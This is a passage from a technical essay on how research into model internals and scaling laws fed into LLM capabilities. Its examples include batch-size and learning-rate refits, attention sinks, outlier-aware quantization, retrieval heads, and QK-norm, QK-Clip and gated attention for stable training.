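To test the predicted batch size, the team trained a model with 10.8 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. The old recipe, with batches of 12.6 million tokens, ended at a loss of 1.5774. The predicted batch size of 25.2 million tokens reduced the loss to 1.5702. Batches of 37.7 million gave 1.5707, which is not significantly different. The team also tried the common practice of starting with small batches and gradually enlarging them, but dropped it because it took 18.8% more update steps and didn't improve the final loss.

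To test the learning rate, the team trained a much larger model, with 156 billion parameters, on 419 billion tokens. They compared the old recipe with the new prediction and three nearby settings, and averaged scores across seven benchmarks.

| Setting | Batch size (tokens) | Learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 4.2 million | 0.00068 | 56.41 |
| New prediction | 8.4 million | 0.00176 | 60.55 |
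| Learning rate divided by √2 | 8.4 million | 0.00124 | 59.14 |
| Learning rate multiplied by √2 | 8.4 million | 0.00249 | 60.10 |
| Batch 25% larger, with matching learning rate | 10.5 million | 0.00201 | 60.06 |

The old recipe ended with a loss 0.0078 higher than the new prediction. The final losses of the four new settings were within 0.0007 of one another, close to the noise level, but their average scores differ by up to 1.4 points, so the exact size of the 4.1-point gain over the old recipe isn't very reliable. Even so, the worst of the four beat the old recipe by 2.7 points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

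These runs show how much a developer can lose by keeping out-of-date settings, but not that a scaling law was the only way to find better ones. The old recipe suited a different architecture and optimizer, so any competent team would have retuned it somehow. The learning rate also didn't need to be exact, since the results were nearly as good with it about 40% higher or 30% lower. A rough guess from small experiments might have been enough. However, the old rate was too low by a factor of 2.6, and the team could hardly have discovered that by trial and error on a model of this size.

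The refit was also only one part of a larger redesign, and most of the report is about changes to the architecture. The finished model roughly matched the performance of a predecessor with 397 billion parameters and used about a ninth of the training compute.

Qwen's refit was capabilities research, so it isn't spillover. But Qwen's report cites Kaplan and colleagues for the kind of scaling law it refitted. If the founders' account of that work is right, a method from OpenAI's safety team was still helping to set the learning rate of a major Chinese model six years later. Very little interpretability research can be linked so clearly to a production model.

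### How abilities form during training

Other researchers study how particular abilities appear during training. They look at the same process as people who fit scaling laws, but focus on what the network has learned at each point, most of which a falling loss curve doesn't show.

Their best-known example is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. They trained small networks on tasks such as modular addition, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The networks soon memorized the training examples but failed on new ones. After many more passes through the same data, they suddenly learned to solve new examples too.

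In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one of these networks added numbers. It represented each number as a set of waves and combined them, much as one adds angles on a circle. This mechanism developed gradually while performance on new examples stayed poor. Performance then improved suddenly when training removed the memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues hoped that measuring such hidden progress would help people predict abilities that seem to appear without warning.

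Some researchers have tried to put grokking to practical use. In 2024 Jaerin Lee and colleagues reported that strengthening the slow-changing part of the updates made small networks grok up to 50 times sooner. The same speedup would be a large gain for language models, but it probably doesn't carry over to them. Grokking usually happens when a network sees a small dataset many times, whereas a language model sees most of its training text only once or a few times.

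Singular learning theory is more mathematical. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it to explain learning in models where many different settings of the weights give the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. Its central formula gives each kind of solution a cost:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Learning favours the solution with the lowest value of *nL* + λ log *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average loss, and λ is the learning coefficient, which measures how complex the solution is. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 50. The simple solution has the lower value until there are about 43,000 examples, after which the complex one does. The theory therefore predicts sudden changes in what a model learns as data accumulates. However, it describes an idealized learner that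 weighs all possible solutions, and how well it describes ordinary training is still an open question.

Developmental interpretability uses singular learning theory to divide training into stages. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues repeatedly estimated the learning coefficient while training a small transformer with two attention layers. They used the estimates to identify stages in which the model learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and then the parts of an induction head. Supporters hope to notice dangerous abilities or values as they form, while developers can still address them.

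So far these studies have mostly improved understanding of small models. No developer has documented using grokking or the learning coefficient to train a released model. Reliable versions of these tools could help capabilities, because developers who can tell when a useful ability forms could look for data that makes it form sooner. But researchers in developmental interpretability have to explain a good deal before anyone can use their work, whereas scaling laws were useful as soon as they had been fitted, even though nobody could explain why they held.

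### Whether scaling laws count as interpretability

Scaling laws fall outside the strict definition of interpretability, which requires studying a model's internals. Kaplan and colleagues compare them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

μP is harder to classify. Yang, Hu and colleagues measured how much particular activations changed over the first few training steps at different widths. They found that attention scores blew up in wide networks while token vectors did not, and changed the training rule to fix it. This is a causal account of a network's internals, tested by intervention, though it says nothing about what the network has learned. Grokking and developmental interpretability are the easiest to count as interpretability, and have had the least practical effect.

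Developers seem to have used this research less the closer it comes to ordinary interpretability. Leaving scaling laws out of the comparison would make interpretability look safer, but it would also omit the best-documented case of people on a safety team producing knowledge that developers everywhere went on to use. That case matters to safety researchers whatever they call their field, because many of them still make forecasts. Researchers who warn about a dangerous ability by plotting how it grows with compute also show developers how much compute they need to get it.

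## Findings about attention and outliers that make models cheaper to run

Developers have made little use of grokking or the learning coefficient, but findings from other close studies of models' internals have reached products within months. Most of these studies identified ways to make models more efficient, such as computation that engineers can skip or compress, or values they can store at lower precision. When a study finds that certain stored values hardly affect the output, for example, engineers can act on that finding with little further work.

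### Attention sinks and StreamingLLM

The cache of keys and values that a model keeps while generating text grows with every token. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) calculated in *DuoAttention* that Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, needs at least 137 GB to cache a million tokens, which is more than a single 80 GB graphics processor (GPU) can hold.

The obvious remedy, keeping only the most recent tokens, fails. In the summer of 2023 Guangxuan Xiao, then an intern at Meta, found that models produced nonsense as soon as the first few tokens left the cache. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, measured the damage with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. They ran Llama 2 13B on a book of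 65,000 tokens with room for 1,024 tokens in the cache. Keeping only the most recent tokens gave a perplexity of 5,158, while keeping the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020 gave 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered.

Xiao and his co-authors found that most heads beyond the first two layers give the first tokens a large share of their attention. They named these tokens attention sinks and traced them to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. Suppose a head gives 1,000 irrelevant tokens a score of 0 and the first token a score of 8. Since *e*⁸ is about 2,981, the first token gets about 75% of the attention and the others share 25%. If engineers delete the first token, the others share 100%, and the head adds four times as much irrelevant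 information to the residual stream. The first token suits the role of attention sink because each token is visible only from its own position onwards, so only the first is visible from every position in the text.

The StreamingLLM method permanently keeps the first four tokens in the cache, along with a window of recent ones. It numbers tokens by their place in the cache, so if the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8 of the text, the model treats them as tokens 0 to 6. This keeps positions within the range used in training. Several model families stayed stable over 4 million tokens without retraining.

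StreamingLLM's reported speedup was up to 22.2-fold per token over a method that recomputes the whole window for every new token, the only alternative that gave acceptable text. StreamingLLM doesn't lengthen a model's memory, since the model can't use anything that has left the window. It is useful for a chatbot that has to keep running, but not for questions about a long document.

Companies adopted the method quickly. Intel added it to its software in October 2023, followed by Hugging Face in December and NVIDIA in January 2024, according to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, Xiao's own account of the work.

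### Massive activations

Softmax explains why heads need a sink, but not how the first token gets such a high score. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) partly explains this by showing that a few values in the residual stream are enormous. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. For a short text, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values at a given layer were this extreme. They always appeared in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

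Setting those four values to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their averages left it at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these values but uses them as constants, which carry no information about the particular text.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the constants produce sinks. In the models tested, an early feed-forward layer creates the huge values at the first position for over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary. Normalization then divides the vector by its size, which shrinks everything except the huge entries. The result is nearly the same vector in every text. Each head can turn it into a nearly constant key, and in many heads this key gets a high score from almost any query.

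They also trained 7-billion-parameter models to test whether attention sinks require massive activations. Adding a second normalization step, after each part of a layer, cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. The measured level of attention sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%, and perplexity improved slightly. Although the two usually occur together, a model can therefore have sinks without extreme activations.

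Later work has traced the origin more precisely but has not yet produced much practical gain. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single entry in the input to that feed-forward layer controls whether the massive activations appear. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, weakened the activations' influence in a fine-tuned Qwen model and raised its scores on five tests by less than one point each.

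### Learned sinks in gpt-oss

If attention heads need somewhere to put spare attention, developers can provide a place for it. Xiao, Tian and their co-authors trained a 160-million-parameter model with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training text. The model needed only that token to stay stable, while an ordinary model did best with several. Sun, Chen and their co-authors gave each head of a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value. The model performed as well as it did without them and did not develop massive activations.

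In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Each attention head in them has a learned number, *s*, in the denominator of the softmax:

weight on token i = e^(xᵢ) / (e^s + Σⱼ e^(xⱼ))

Here *xᵢ* is the head's score for token *i*. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards *s*'s share and doesn't scale the other weights back up. In the earlier example, an *s* of 8 would have the same effect as the first token, since the irrelevant tokens would again share only about 25%. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports the same design in MiMo-V2-Flash, a Xiaomi model.

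MIT HAN Lab says OpenAI explicitly attributes the design to StreamingLLM. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) only describes the learned number as "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks". The programmer Evan Miller proposed off-by-one attention in a 2023 blog post, which suggested adding 1 to the denominator. Since *e*⁰ is 1, Miller's formula is OpenAI's with *s* fixed at 0, and OpenAI's version looks more like his than like a sink token. The model card gives no measurement of what the learned number contributes.

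It is also unclear how completely the learned number replaces the old behaviour. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found no attention sinks or massive activations on the real tokens that gpt-oss processes. But *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reported sinks that appear and disappear from layer to layer in the smaller gpt-oss model, and suggested that the model still relies on massive activations at the first token. Alibaba's Qwen team instead reduced sinks by adding a gate to attention, mainly to make training more stable.

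### Storing numbers in fewer bits

Outliers had already caused trouble for engineers working on quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. The common 8-bit method converts values to whole numbers from −127 to 127. It divides 127 by the largest absolute value in a group, multiplies every value in the group by the result, and rounds. To recover the values, it divides by the same factor. The table shows this method applied to four ordinary values, with and without an outlier of 60 in their group.

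| Original value | Stored without the outlier | Recovered | Stored with the outlier | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 32 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.47 |
| −0.8 | −85 | −0.80 | −2 | −0.94 |
| 1.2 | 127 | 1.20 | 3 | 1.42 |

The outlier takes up almost the whole range, so the other values get only a few of the available levels, and 0.3 and 0.5 become identical.

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) showed that outliers were why 8-bit methods failed on large models. A model with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 outliers in a single input text, all in six entries of the residual stream's vector. Unlike massive activations, these outliers appear at most tokens, and the two occur in different entries. Engineers couldn't delete the outliers, because setting the six entries to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for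 the same number of random entries.

LLM.int8() keeps the outlier entries in 16 bits and stores everything else, over 99.9% of the values, in 8. On a model with 13 billion parameters, ordinary 8-bit quantization raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, while LLM.int8() kept it at 12.45. It cut memory use by almost half compared with 16-bit, but splitting the computation between two precisions slowed down smaller models.

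Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, avoided the split. They observed that the outliers stay in the same entries for every token and that the weights contain no comparable extremes. SmoothQuant therefore divides each outlier activation by a fixed factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. For example, an activation of 60 times a weight of 0.5 is 30. With a factor of about 11, both numbers become roughly 5.5, so the product is unchanged but neither number is extreme. This allowed 8-bit arithmetic throughout the large matrix multiplications, making models up to 1.56 times as fast and halving their memory use. SmoothQuant also preserved the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, which one standard 8-bit method had reduced from 71.6% to 31.7% on four tests, about what guessing would give.

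Smoothing isn't enough at 4 bits, which allow only about 16 levels. *Rotated Runtime Smooth* (2024) explains that the outliers smoothing moves into the weights now cause errors there. Some outliers also appear at only a few tokens, so a fixed factor large enough for them shrinks the normal values at other tokens almost to nothing. Newer methods rotate the vector, which spreads an outlier over all its entries. For example, a single value of 60 in a vector with 4,096 entries can become 4,096 values with a magnitude of about 0.94. The model still computes the same result if the weights are rotated to match. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) found that smoothing and then rotating usually gave the smallest error of the approaches it compared.

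Low-precision storage is now routine. OpenAI post-trained the gpt-oss models with their expert weights, which make up over 90% of all parameters, stored at 4.25 bits each. This lets the larger model run on one 80 GB GPU. MIT HAN Lab speculates that the learned sinks helped make this possible. That is doubtful, because sinks are linked to extreme activations, whereas the model card describes quantizing only weights, which are easier to quantize than activations.

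### Retrieval heads

StreamingLLM discards the middle of a long text, where the answer to a question may be. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that retrieve such answers. They hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. They gave each head a retrieval score, which is the fraction of the hidden sentence's tokens that the head attended to most strongly as the model copied each one.

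In every model tested, only about 3% to 6% of attention heads had an average score above 0.1. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the test below 50%, while disabling random heads did much less damage. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluently but made things up. For example, when the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, one model suggested going to the beach. Disabling the heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to keep referring back to the question.

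Wu and his co-authors suggested that methods for compressing the cache should leave the cache for retrieval heads uncompressed. Six months later, DuoAttention did this, keeping the full cache for those heads and only the sinks and recent tokens for the rest.

DuoAttention chooses the heads through training rather than by their retrieval scores. It gives each head an adjustable mixture of full and restricted attention, then trains only the mixing proportions by having the model recall ten random passages from a long text. A penalty pushes each head towards restricted attention unless that makes the model's internal output worse. Xiao, Tang and their co-authors found that this method identified the important heads better than attention scores did, since a head's effect also depends on the values it copies.

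| Type of model | Heads with a full cache | Memory saving | Speedup in generating text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each head has its own keys and values | 25% | up to 2.55-fold | up to 2.18-fold |
| Several heads share keys and values, as in most newer models | 50% | up to 1.67-fold | up to 1.50-fold |

Accuracy fell only slightly. Combined with quantization, the method let Llama 3 8B handle 3.3 million tokens on one GPU.

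*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) tries to improve retrieval heads directly so that models handle long texts better. But developers can also decide before training which parts of a model attend to the whole text. In gpt-oss, half the layers attend only to a window of 128 tokens and the other half to the whole text. OpenAI credits that pattern to GPT-3, which predates the research on retrieval heads by four years.

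### Stopping early and removing layers

Engineers can also save computation by running fewer layers. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist converted the residual stream at intermediate layers of GPT-2 directly into next-token predictions, a technique called the logit lens. These predictions often converged on the model's final prediction well before the last layer.

Early exit uses this by stopping computation for a token once the intermediate prediction looks certain enough. Tal Schuster and colleagues at Google reported speedups of up to threefold in 2022. Early exit is awkward in practice because later tokens need keys and values from the layers that an earlier token skipped. Systems that serve many users at once also process their tokens together, so a token that finishes early may have to wait for the others. In 2024 Mostafa Elhoushi and colleagues at Meta trained models to draft several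 tokens with their early layers and then check the drafts with the remaining layers, which gave speedups of up to 2.16-fold.

Other researchers remove layers permanently. Andrey Gromov and colleagues compared the vectors entering and leaving each block of layers, cut the block that changed the vector least, and briefly retrained the model. In 2024 they reported that some open models could lose up to half their layers with little drop in their scores on question-answering tests. These tests mostly check knowledge and can miss other damage. When NVIDIA researchers halved the number of layers in Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting model was faster than a version of similar size with narrower layers, but less accurate, especially in mathematics.

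NVIDIA used a related approach for its Llama-Nemotron models in 2025, removing attention from some layers of existing Llama models and shrinking some feed-forward layers. An automated search selected these changes by testing their effect on the model's outputs, which did not require understanding what any layer did. Neither early exit nor the removal of whole layers has become as common as quantization.

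### Whether these savings are spillover

Most of this work doesn't meet the definition of capability spillover, because the researchers set out to make models cheaper to run. Dettmers and the SmoothQuant team wanted large models to fit on less hardware, and Xiao writes that the work on attention sinks began as a practical engineering problem. The work would still count as interpretability under Potts's broad definition, which is fair, since the researchers looked inside models and tested their explanations by intervening.

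The research on massive activations is closer to spillover. Sun, Chen and their co-authors mainly wanted to understand models, and mentioned compression as one possible use. However, LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant were already available, and the gpt-oss model card refers to earlier ideas in its explanation of the models' learned sinks.

Retrieval heads are the best candidate for an interpretability finding that made models cheaper to run. Wu and his co-authors presented their discovery as a step forward for mechanistic interpretability and took "important inspiration" from induction heads, which a safety-minded team at Anthropic had studied. DuoAttention then saved a large amount of memory by using the idea that a few heads matter most, though it replaced the method for finding them. But Wu's paper had recommended research on cache compression, and it shares two authors with DuoAttention, so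 Wu's team was already thinking about efficiency.

Most of these savings would probably have come soon anyway. Engineers can hardly overlook a perplexity of 5,158, and several groups were close to the explanation in 2023. In June, Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues at Qualcomm traced outliers to attention heads learning to do nothing. Miller published his blog post in July, and in August Chi Han and colleagues described a method that also kept the first tokens and a window of recent ones. If a safety researcher had discovered attention sinks that spring and kept quiet, developers would probably have waited only a few months longer for these savings.

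## Activation measurements behind stable training of large models

Attention scores and outliers also matter during training, when a problem can do far more harm than increasing memory use. A large model's loss normally falls smoothly for weeks. Occasionally it jumps within a few steps, which engineers call a loss spike. Many spikes fade on their own, but some lead to divergence, where the loss never comes back down and the rest of the run is useless.

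Engineers then have to return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before the trouble, change something and train again from there. They lose all the computation since that checkpoint. A developer who fears spikes will also choose a lower learning rate, and the model may then learn less from the same compute. Alibaba's Qwen team, in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, counts a spike whenever the loss exceeds its median over a window of 201 steps by more than 0.1. That threshold is about 14 times the improvement in loss the team got from a better batch size.

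A run can go well for a long time before it spikes. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, summarize a likely reason, which involves the curvature of the loss (how sharply it bends as the weights change). Suppose a weight is a distance *x* from its best value, the curvature is λ and the learning rate is η. One step of ordinary gradient descent changes the distance to

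(1 − ηλ)x

If the learning rate η times the curvature λ is 0.5, each step halves the weight's distance from the minimum. If ηλ is 2.5, the weight overshoots and ends up 1.5 times as far away on the other side, and the next step takes it further still. Curvature tends to rise during training until ηλ reaches the stability limit of 2. The loss then jumps, and the weights bounce around until they reach a flatter region.

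Measuring curvature in a large model takes a lot of compute, so engineers mostly track simpler quantities: the largest attention score in each head, the largest activation in each layer, and the gradient norm. The gradient gives the direction and strength of the change to each weight, and the norm is the gradient's overall size. Many developers also clip the gradient, shrinking it whenever the norm exceeds a threshold.

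Even these checks take some engineering, because fast attention software never stores the full table of scores, and computing it separately would slow down every layer. *Motif 3* (2026), a paper on a mixture-of-experts model, describes reusing the running maxima that the software already keeps while it computes softmax, so the check adds almost no computation.

### When attention scores grow too large

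In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google trained an image model with 22 billion parameters and traced instability in its training to attention scores, also called logits, that had grown very large. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between attention weights, so large scores can put nearly all the attention on one token. With scores of 20, 10 and 0, the top token gets more than 99.99% of the attention. The head then copies from that token alone, and training can barely correct it because small changes to its queries and keys hardly affect the attention weights.

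Dehghani's team solved this with query-key normalization (QK-norm), which rescales every query and key to a standard size before taking their dot product. In a head whose keys have 128 entries, this limits the scores to about 11, apart from a learned scaling factor. Google later put normalization inside attention in its Gemma 3 models, and *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) used the Gemma 3 design in its experiments.

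Few researchers can afford to study training failures in models with 22 billion parameters. Wortsman and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found that small models fail in the same way if the learning rate is high enough, and that the same remedies work. Without QK-norm, their larger models diverged at lower learning rates. With it, they could train models at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, including a model with 1.2 billion parameters at 0.3. The maximal update parametrization (μP) kept the best learning rate steady as model width changed, but did not remove the need for QK-norm at high learning rates.

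They also used the scores to predict whether a model would diverge. In their experiments, every model whose largest score passed 10,000 diverged. They plotted the largest score early in training against model size, fitted a curve, and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it diverged, and its largest score was close to the curve's prediction.

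This left open whether large scores cause the damage or merely accompany it. To test this, Wortsman and colleagues raised the scores in a small, 10-million-parameter network to chosen levels. Its loss began to worsen when the scores reached around 1,000. At 10,000, the network did worse than one with no attention or feed-forward layers, so scores of that size can do serious harm by themselves.

Monitoring internal quantities also revealed an unexpected problem with the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients plus a tiny constant, normally 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. Wortsman and colleagues noticed that gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, and were approaching 10⁻⁸. When gradients are about that small, the constant roughly halves each update. Lowering it to 10⁻¹⁵, a change to one setting, improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter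 model.

### QK-Clip in Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. The company trained it with Muon, an optimizer that helps a model learn more from each token than Adam does by evening out how much each update changes a weight matrix in different directions. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that attention scores exploded more often with Muon than with AdamW, a common version of Adam. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the largest scores quickly passed 1,000.

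QK-norm wasn't an option, because Kimi K2 uses a compressed form of attention that never computes its keys in full when the model is running. The developers instead invented QK-Clip, which acts on the weights. After each update, it checks the largest score, *S*, that each head has just produced. If *S* exceeds a threshold of 100, it multiplies the weights that produce the head's queries and keys by

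√(100 / S)

For example, if a head reaches a score of 400, QK-Clip halves both sets of weights, which brings the score down to 100. The parts of the head that encode word positions need slightly different treatment, because heads share some of them. The method doesn't change the other heads, since only a few ever have exploding scores.

Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The largest attention scores stayed at the limit of 100 for about the first 30% of training, then drifted down, so QK-Clip was eventually hardly needed. In the launch announcement, Kimi presented this as a demonstration that the method was robust. But nobody trained a trillion-parameter model without QK-Clip for comparison, so the main evidence that such a model would have failed is the smaller trial.

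Motif 3's developers later adopted the method, but in preliminary tests it kept shrinking keys shared by several heads faster than training could restore them, until the key weights had almost vanished. Scores can also far exceed the threshold of 100 in a finished, widely used model. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a largest score of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Between 26 and 28 of the model's heads exceeded 100, all of which use attention sinks, and further training hardly changed the largest score. A high score may therefore be harmless if it is stable, but a continuing rise is a warning sign.

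### Gated attention

QK-norm and QK-Clip limit scores without asking why a model produces extreme values in the first place. Alibaba's Qwen team came to that question through its 2025 comparison of over 30 variants of gated attention. Qiu and colleagues tested many of them on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The best variant puts a gate on the output of each attention head:

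Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here *Y* is the head's output, *X* is the normalized residual stream at the current token, *W* is a learned matrix and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gate entry of 0.1 reduces the matching output entry to a tenth of its value. The table compares gates in different places with other ways of adding parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

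| Change to the model | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| 16 more query heads | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| 4 more experts | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.84 |
| Gate on the keys | 25 million | 6.016 | 59.18 |
| Gate on the values | 25 million | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Gate on each head's output | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| The same, with a single number per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.05 |
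| Gate after the heads' outputs are combined | 100 million | 6.017 | 59.41 |

The gate with a single number per head achieved most of the gain with under 1% of the full version's parameters. Gating added less than 2% to the running time.

Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gate's benefit to its position between two matrices in each head. One matrix produces the values, and the other converts the head's output back to the width of the residual stream. With only a weighted sum between them, the two are equivalent to a single matrix of limited flexibility. A gate between them breaks this equivalence, but a gate after the second matrix doesn't, and it barely helped. Normalizing each head's output also breaks the equivalence, and it lowered perplexity to 5.847 with almost no extra parameters.

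They also found a benefit in gates that are mostly closed. The best gate had an average value of only 0.116. When they changed the formula so that the gate could never fall below 0.5, perplexity rose to 5.900. It was slightly higher, at 5.917, with a gate that did not depend on the current token.

A nearly closed gate gives a head a simple way to contribute nothing, which it would otherwise do through an attention sink. With gating, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. Gated models also performed better when the team extended them to longer texts than they had trained on. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.82 on a long-text benchmark, compared with 31.65 for the ordinary one.

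The gate also made training more stable. In a test with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, the ordinary model diverged at a learning rate of 0.008, while the gated model trained normally and reached a perplexity of 7.078. At a lower rate of 0.0053, the gated model reached 7.101 and the ordinary model reached 7.363. Most of the improvement in perplexity therefore came from the gate, and the higher learning rate it allowed added only a little.

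Qiu and colleagues suggested that gated models were more stable because smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. Their follow-up experiment suggests that this is not the full explanation. They capped the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers of an ungated model at 300, and then at 100, before adding them to the residual stream. The model still failed to train properly at a learning rate of 0.008.

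Alibaba put the gate into Qwen3-Next, which it released in September 2025. This meets the standard for adoption. But Qwen3-Next differs from earlier Qwen models in other ways too, so its performance can't show how much the gate contributed at that size.

### Outliers as a volume control

Capping activations didn't help, so perhaps the outliers serve a purpose. In January 2026, Qiu and colleagues proposed that outliers rescale the other entries in a vector through normalization. A typical normalization layer divides a vector by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average of its squared entries. If a vector has 4,096 entries, all of size 1, its RMS is 1 and normalization leaves it unchanged. If one entry grows to 64, the RMS rises to about 1.41 and normalization shrinks the others to about 0.71. If it grows to 200, they shrink to about 0.3. The model can therefore rescale the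 rest of the vector by changing one entry.

Attention sinks do something similar through softmax, where one large score shrinks the weights on every other token. In both cases the outlier rescales everything else but adds little itself, because the model then scales it down. Sink tokens have unusually small value vectors, and normalization layers multiply outlier entries by learned factors as low as 0.004, while most of these factors are close to 1.

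To test this, the team trained a series of 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. They tried replacing normalization with a function that squashes each entry separately, so no entry could affect another. They also tried clipping outliers while keeping normalization, and adding explicit gates.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 6,000 | 1.964 |
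| Normalization replaced, much lower learning rate | 73 | 2.216 |
| Activations clipped at 100 | – | diverged |
| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Attention gate | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Attention gate, activations clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Attention gate and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

GatedNorm is a small gate after each normalization layer. It reads the normalized vector *y* and multiplies each entry of *y* by a number between 0 and 1:

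y′ = y ⊙ σ(W₂ swish(W₁y))

The matrix *W*₁ compresses the vector to as few as 16 numbers, *W*₂ expands it again, and swish is a simple nonlinear function. If the model needs a way to scale its activations up or down, GatedNorm provides one directly, so the outliers should shrink without hurting performance. The outliers did shrink, and the loss improved slightly. In a larger model with about 24 billion parameters, GatedNorm raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.71 to 54.79. The gap was wider after quantization to 4 bits, with scores of 50.89 without GatedNorm and 53.43 with it.

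The experiment that replaced normalization is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because normalization also keeps the whole vector at a manageable size, and losing that effect could explain the damage. The clipping results are better evidence, because clipping at 10 ruined an ordinary model but barely affected one with an attention gate, as one would expect if the gate had replaced the function of the outliers.

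Most modern feed-forward layers use a design called SwiGLU, which usually performs better than an older one called GLU but produces larger outliers. The hypothesis also suggests that these outliers are why SwiGLU performs better. If so, its advantage should disappear once a model has gates. Without gates, GLU's loss was 0.011 higher than SwiGLU's, but with both kinds of gate it was 0.003 lower. The 0.003 difference is too small to show that GLU is better, but SwiGLU no longer had an advantage. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why models need to rescale their activations.

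### The Gated Residual and the Qwen3.8 stress tests

The Qwen team built GatedNorm into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model whose learning rate and batch size they reset with new scaling laws. Its residual stream has four parallel branches instead of one, an idea the team took from earlier research by others. In the team's version, the Gated Residual, each layer normalizes the four branches, multiplies every entry by a gate, and averages the results to get its input. It then adds its output to each branch with a separate strength:

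x = ¼ Σᵢ Gᵢ ⊙ Norm(Rᵢ)

Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ + sᵢy

*R*ᵢ is one of the branches, *G*ᵢ is its gate, *y* is the layer's output and *s*ᵢ is a number between 0 and 2. In a 25-billion-parameter test model, the Gated Residual reduced the loss from 1.617 to 1.590 and raised the average benchmark score from 50.91 to 54.66. Much of this improvement came from the extra width, since four branches with fixed mixing weights already gave a loss of 1.596 and a score of 52.49.

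Before the full training run, the team applied Wortsman's method as a stress test, training models of the same test size at multiples of the best learning rate and keeping the rate constant instead of lowering it. At twice the best rate, the previous Qwen architecture with AdamW had 4.3 spikes per 10,000 steps. At four times the best rate, it had 183, while a model with Muon and the Gated Residual had none.

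That comparison changes both the optimizer and the architecture, so the team also trained two models that differed only in whether they used GatedNorm. Both used AdamW at three times the best learning rate. GatedNorm reduced spikes from 32.0 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps, and the number of times the gradient norm crossed the clipping threshold from 256 to 20. This is only one pair of runs, but drops this large are probably not due to chance.

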